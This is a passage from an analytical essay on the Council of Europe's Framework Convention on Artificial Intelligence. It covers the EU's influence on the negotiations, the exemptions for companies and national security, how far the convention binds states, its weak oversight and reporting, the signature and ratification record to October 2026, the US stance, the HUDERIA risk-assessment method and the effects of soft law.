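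At the September 2022 plenary, the Commission also unexpectedly asked for more time to align the two texts. According to Global Partners Digital (2022), this effectively stopped EU members from negotiating individually for a while. Statewatch cites a Euractiv report that the Commission had already told these members in August to hold back. In January 2023, the EU warned that CAI might not finish until after the EU had adopted the AI Act. CAI had planned to conclude by November 2023, but its final plenary ended on 14 March 2024, one day after the date that the Council of Europe gives for the Act's adoption.

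The outcome suits the EU, which can meet its obligations on private firms through its existing AI Act. The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's report on the vote, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the convention as a global baseline and the AI Act as the higher standard.

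The convention prohibits no AI practices, whereas the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits some outright, and parties outside the EU do not have to copy the Act's rules for companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, therefore exaggerated when she greeted the signing with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global" (quoted in De La Feld, 2024, *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*).

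### The criticisms and the replies

Critics objected most widely to how the convention treats companies. In a March 2024 open letter, civil society groups wrote that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer in the negotiations, saw an "important protection gap", since private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. In the opinion that Ævarsdóttir drafted, PACE's legal affairs committee called the different treatment of private firms "a significant loophole" and urged every member state to apply the convention's chapters to them in full.

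The reply is that a looser treaty can have more members. Ævarsdóttir accepted that the negotiators had to accommodate different legal and political traditions, and saw global reach as part of the convention's value. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributed the convention's treatment of public and private actors to the context in which states negotiated it. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed the convention, but none had ratified it by October 2026.

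The campaigners who wrote to Blinken proposed instead that the United States take an exception for itself and leave the safeguards in place for everyone else. The declarations partly achieve this, since Norway can apply the full chapters whatever the United States decides. But every party can choose the weaker option, and the first state to do so was Ukraine, a member of the Council of Europe.

The security exemption drew similar objections. In July 2023 a joint civil society statement, reported in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), opposed blanket exemptions for national security and defence. ENNHRI pointed out that existing human rights treaties allow states to restrict rights for national security, but only under conditions. PACE's committee proposed the same approach for the convention. It wanted to let a party restrict the convention's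 application where this was "necessary" for security or defence, and to remove the separate exclusion for defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted Article 3 without either change.

PACE's version would also have let governments protect their security interests, as long as any restriction was necessary. An intelligence service, for example, would not have had to tell everyone on its watchlist how the system had picked them out. The defence exclusion is easier to justify because it repeats a limit in the Council of Europe's statute, which has no equivalent limit for national security.

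The exemptions for companies and intelligence agencies do not cancel anyone's existing rights. Article 21 preserves the obligations that states have under other treaties and their own laws. Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, states must also protect people against abuses by private actors. A supermarket customer or a person on a watchlist can therefore still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights.

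This is a real safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for a treaty. If CAHAI was right about the gaps in existing law, people sent back to that law still face those gaps, and they lose the convention's rules on documentation and complaints. The safeguard is weaker still for people in the United States, Canada or Japan, who cannot take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights.

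The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection watchdog, criticised the convention even though its staff were part of the EU delegation. It warned on 11 March 2024 that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the convention differently and undermine legal certainty. It also objected to the lack of "red lines" against unacceptable uses. States can address both criticisms by adding detail later and going further in their own law. However, the first declarations support the EDPS's warning about uneven application, since a shop using face recognition would be subject to the convention's full chapters in Norway and to unspecified measures in Ukraine.

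## How far the convention binds states

The Council of Europe's web page *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* presents the convention as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI policy documents, called it non-binding as of March 2026. Both are right, because "binding" can mean at least four things. The convention is binding in form, because it is a treaty, but as of 23 October 2026 too few states have consented for it to take effect. "Binding" can also mean that a treaty's duties are precise enough that a state could clearly break them, or that somebody has the power to check on states and make them comply. The convention is fairly weak in both of these respects.

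### Legal form

Most duties in the convention begin with "each Party shall", which makes them legally binding. Apart from the choice over private firms, a party cannot choose which provisions to accept. Many treaties let states exempt themselves from particular provisions through reservations, but the convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. Under it, a federal government that cannot make its states or provinces legislate only has to tell them about the convention and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the rules for a city police force might depend on the state it was in.

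Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the choice over private firms made the treaty not especially legally binding. This is a fair criticism of how much the treaty requires, but parties are still legally bound by the obligations it does impose.

Any party can withdraw from the convention. Withdrawal takes effect three to four months after the party gives notice, so a new government could take its country out within six months of taking office.

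### How precise the duties are

The duties on transparency, remedies and risk management each combine a firm requirement with a good deal of discretion.

| Duty | What each party must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 8) | Have transparency and oversight requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content | What is adequate for each context and risk |
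| Remedies (Article 14) | Provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, have information about risky systems documented, and let people complain | When it is appropriate to give that information to the people affected |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring and records | How strict the measures are, and when a system needs testing before use |

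All three articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. A state whose law is already adequate can therefore ratify without changing anything, which is sensible, but a state whose law is inadequate can also claim that its existing measures are enough.

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so it adds none to those a state already owes. The next paragraph adds a duty to ensure that, if an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the documented information is sufficient for the people affected to contest decisions. Suppose a city uses such a system to rank applicants for social housing and tells a rejected applicant only that she scored 41 out of 100. The score alone would hardly be enough. But the state has to give her the information only "where appropriate and applicable", and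 a government could argue that revealing how the ranking works would help people cheat.

Article 16 is more detailed about procedure than about results. No clause says how much risk is too much.

A state with no complaints procedure at all would breach even the loose duty in Article 14, even if it appealed to context. It is much harder to show that a slow or underfunded procedure is not "effective", so the convention is more useful against governments that do nothing than against those that do too little.

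The convention creates no new rights and only applies existing ones to AI, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on interviews about the negotiations. Hoxtell expected states to carry it out unevenly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the jurisdictions it covered had negotiated or signed the convention, but that doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

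The main defence of the general wording is that it will last. According to GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), a policy brief also by Hoxtell, the negotiators concluded that detailed rules could soon be out of date and might put off potential signatories. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, argued in *Time* magazine that the law had to address future AI. Hoxtell cites the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which is still relevant after more than two decades because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies.

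That comparison is only partly valid. The Budapest Convention describes technology in general terms, but it requires its parties to criminalise specific acts, such as breaking into a computer system. A treaty can therefore be general about technology and precise about duties, so the speed of AI development does not explain why the AI convention is vague about complaints procedures. The wish for more members explains it better. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. They had little to lose within the EU, where the AI Act would apply anyway.

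States can make a framework convention more specific by adding protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the researchers Maas and Villalobos prefer framework conventions because a separate treaty for each AI problem could fragment international law. To keep such a convention from staying too broad, they recommend listing the likely protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them. The Council of Europe's negotiators included neither, and the preamble mentions only that further instruments may follow. Every party must accept an amendment to the convention itself, so a single government could block one.

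Hoxtell also suggests that national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, could use the convention as a benchmark when they apply existing rights. This could give vague wording some practical effect, but it gives the treaty little advantage over soft law. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the court explained that it also interprets the European Convention on Human Rights in the light of non-binding texts, including the Committee of Ministers' recommendations.

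### Who checks on states

Under the convention, the parties' governments will mostly review one another. They will meet as the Conference of the Parties, where they can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, consider amendments and hold public hearings. The convention does not set up a court or an expert committee to supervise them.

Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and dealt with the risks from private firms. The convention does not require anyone to assess or publish the reports. The parties will decide the format and process for reporting once the convention is in force. Parties are to resolve disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, so neither side can take the other to court under the convention unless both agree.

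The duty to supervise AI at home is firmer. Each party must set up or designate at least one oversight body and ensure that it is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Such a body would probably matter more to the rejected housing applicant than the Conference would. However, it oversees the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so if her country's law sets a low standard, the body may have only that standard to enforce.

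GPPi criticises the convention for lacking a clearly defined compliance mechanism, such as independent monitoring. It wants the Conference to publish states' reports, review how they carry out the convention and give civil society a formal role. Hoxtell warns that overly demanding reporting requirements could deter governments that have not yet joined. *Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on governing large numbers of AI agents, argues that the convention sets out values without the institutions to realise them, and that it places obligations on states but not on platforms or agents. The first criticism is largely fair, but the second applies to almost every treaty, since governments normally pass the duties on to companies through national law.

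A framework convention can have stronger supervision than the AI convention does. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities has a committee of independent experts who examine each state's reports. The AI negotiators could have copied this. The Conference may still propose ways to bring in outside experts, though the Committee of Ministers would have to agree.

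### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty register shows ten signatures on the opening day and eleven more over the following 21 months.

| Period | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, the EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Later in 2024 | Montenegro (5 November) |
| 2025 | Canada and Japan (11 February), Liechtenstein (27 February), Switzerland (27 March), Ukraine (15 May), Uruguay (2 September), Bosnia and Herzegovina (9 December) |
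| 2026, to 23 October | Armenia (27 January), North Macedonia (8 May), Albania (15 June) |

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). No one else had ratified it by 23 October. Some websites wrongly report other ratifications. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) reported that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified and that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The register shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed.

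The convention needs four more ratifications. At least three must come from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member.

### Why no EU country has signed

All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, yet none has signed the convention separately. Under EU law, only the EU itself may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules, and the convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act. Before the convention opened for signature, the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the EU governments meet, agreed that "only the Union should become a party" in its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). It repeated this in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the ratification.

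The three Council of Europe member states whose ratification is still needed must therefore come from outside the EU. Of the 19 candidates, 15 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. GPPi recommends that both the EU and its member states ratify swiftly, but the ministers' decision prevents the member states from doing so.

The ministers allowed for one exception. They want the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference, one for each of its members, and if it does not get them, the European Commission should propose letting the EU countries join alongside the EU. This would come too late to help, because the Conference will adopt its rules only after the convention enters into force. It must adopt them by consensus, and the other parties have a reason to object, since the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes even if all 20 other signatories ratified and had one vote each. The Commission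 was also less definite about the exception than the ministers. In its *Statement by the Commission* (2024), it promised only to consider "other appropriate courses of action" if it failed to get the votes.

Once the convention is in force, the EU's ratification will also bind its member states under EU law. The convention should change little for them, since the EU will carry it out exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The ministers also told the Commission not to discuss national security in the Conference.

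If four more signatories, three of them member states, had ratified on 23 October 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 February 2027. The first national reports would then have been due by February 2029, more than nine years after the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI.

The delay also keeps out countries that took no part in the negotiations, because they can join only after the convention enters into force. Even then, they need an invitation and the consent of every party, although Hoxtell describes the convention as universally open to accession. Brazil, Ghana and South Korea are among those that have shown an interest in observing the Council of Europe's work on AI.

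### The American signature

The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but Hoxtell thought the country was highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump. GPPi added that other states might follow the United States and avoid the convention altogether.

American policy since then supports the first prediction. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed international bodies creating AI governance frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", though it was discussing cooperation on cybersecurity and deepfakes. The administration has also left two Council of Europe bodies, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption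 panel* (2026). It left the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, in January 2026 and the anti-corruption group GRECO in September.

None of these moves cancelled the signature on the AI convention, which the register still listed in October. Signature alone has a slight legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

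The second prediction looks weaker so far. Ten countries, including Canada and Japan, have signed since Trump returned to office in January 2025. But signing commits a state to little, and none of the ten has ratified.

### HUDERIA

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and CAI published it in November 2024.

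The city would first describe what the housing software does and where it will be used, to judge whether the risks call for a fuller assessment. It would then work out who might be affected and consult them, including people on the waiting list. Next, it would rate each possible harm by its probability and severity. Severity covers how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Finally, the city would write a plan to avoid or reduce the harms and provide remedies for those that remain. It would repeat these steps when the software or its use changed.

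HUDERIA supplies much of the detail missing from Article 16, but it is voluntary, even for parties to the convention, so it depends on the same goodwill that CAHAI considered insufficient. Governments that have never signed the convention can also use it.

Evidence of HUDERIA's use is limited. Hoxtell reports pilots with member states and observers, and a June 2025 training session, the HUDERIA Academy, that drew 100 participants from 30 countries. The attendance suggests interest, but it doesn't show whether an assessment has ever changed or stopped a system. It was also unclear whether the Council of Europe would have the money to continue the training.

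### What soft law has changed

Soft law on AI has had its clearest effect on the convention itself. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles. They are not legally binding, but Hoxtell counts 48 countries and the EU as having adopted them. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and four months later the Council of Europe's negotiators finished their treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that Article 2 of the treaty follows the revised definition. Japan's delegate had worried in 2020 about the lack of a definition, and soft law supplied one.

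The influence of the OECD's AI principles on what governments do is harder to trace than their influence on a definition. The OECD has recorded more than 1,300 AI policies around the world, most of them non-binding, but governments might have written many of these without the principles.

The effects of CM/Rec(2020)1, the Committee of Ministers' recommendation on algorithms, are even harder to isolate. In March 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to make public institutions assess the human rights impacts of their algorithms, which is close to what the Committee had asked for. Mijatović's review credited the Netherlands with requiring these assessments, but the motion did not create a legal requirement, and the Dutch assessment tool stayed voluntary. Dutch politicians were also reacting to a domestic scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly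 on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

Voluntary rules can later have legal effects. Under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023, AI developers can publish reports on how they manage risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such a report is evidence of due care, because it gives a court a record to read. If judges agree, a voluntary report could affect a company's liability without a new law.

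Soft law is also quick to produce, whatever its aims. In June 2026 Helberg unveiled an American Declaration on AI Opportunity, which urges governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Council of Europe itself announced a new recommendation on AI and education in September 2026, while ratifications of its treaty were still pending.

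None of this proves that guidelines would have achieved more than the treaty. By October 2026 the OECD's principles were seven years old and the convention had not yet entered into force, so there is no treaty record to compare them with. Governments may also agree to recommendations faster because recommendations commit them to less. And if Mijatović was right that some states were waiting for the treaty, its negotiation may have made the earlier soft law less effective. A fair test would compare similar countries on the same duty, some bound by the treaty and others only advised by a recommendation. Even then, the countries that ratified would probably be those most inclined to comply anyway.
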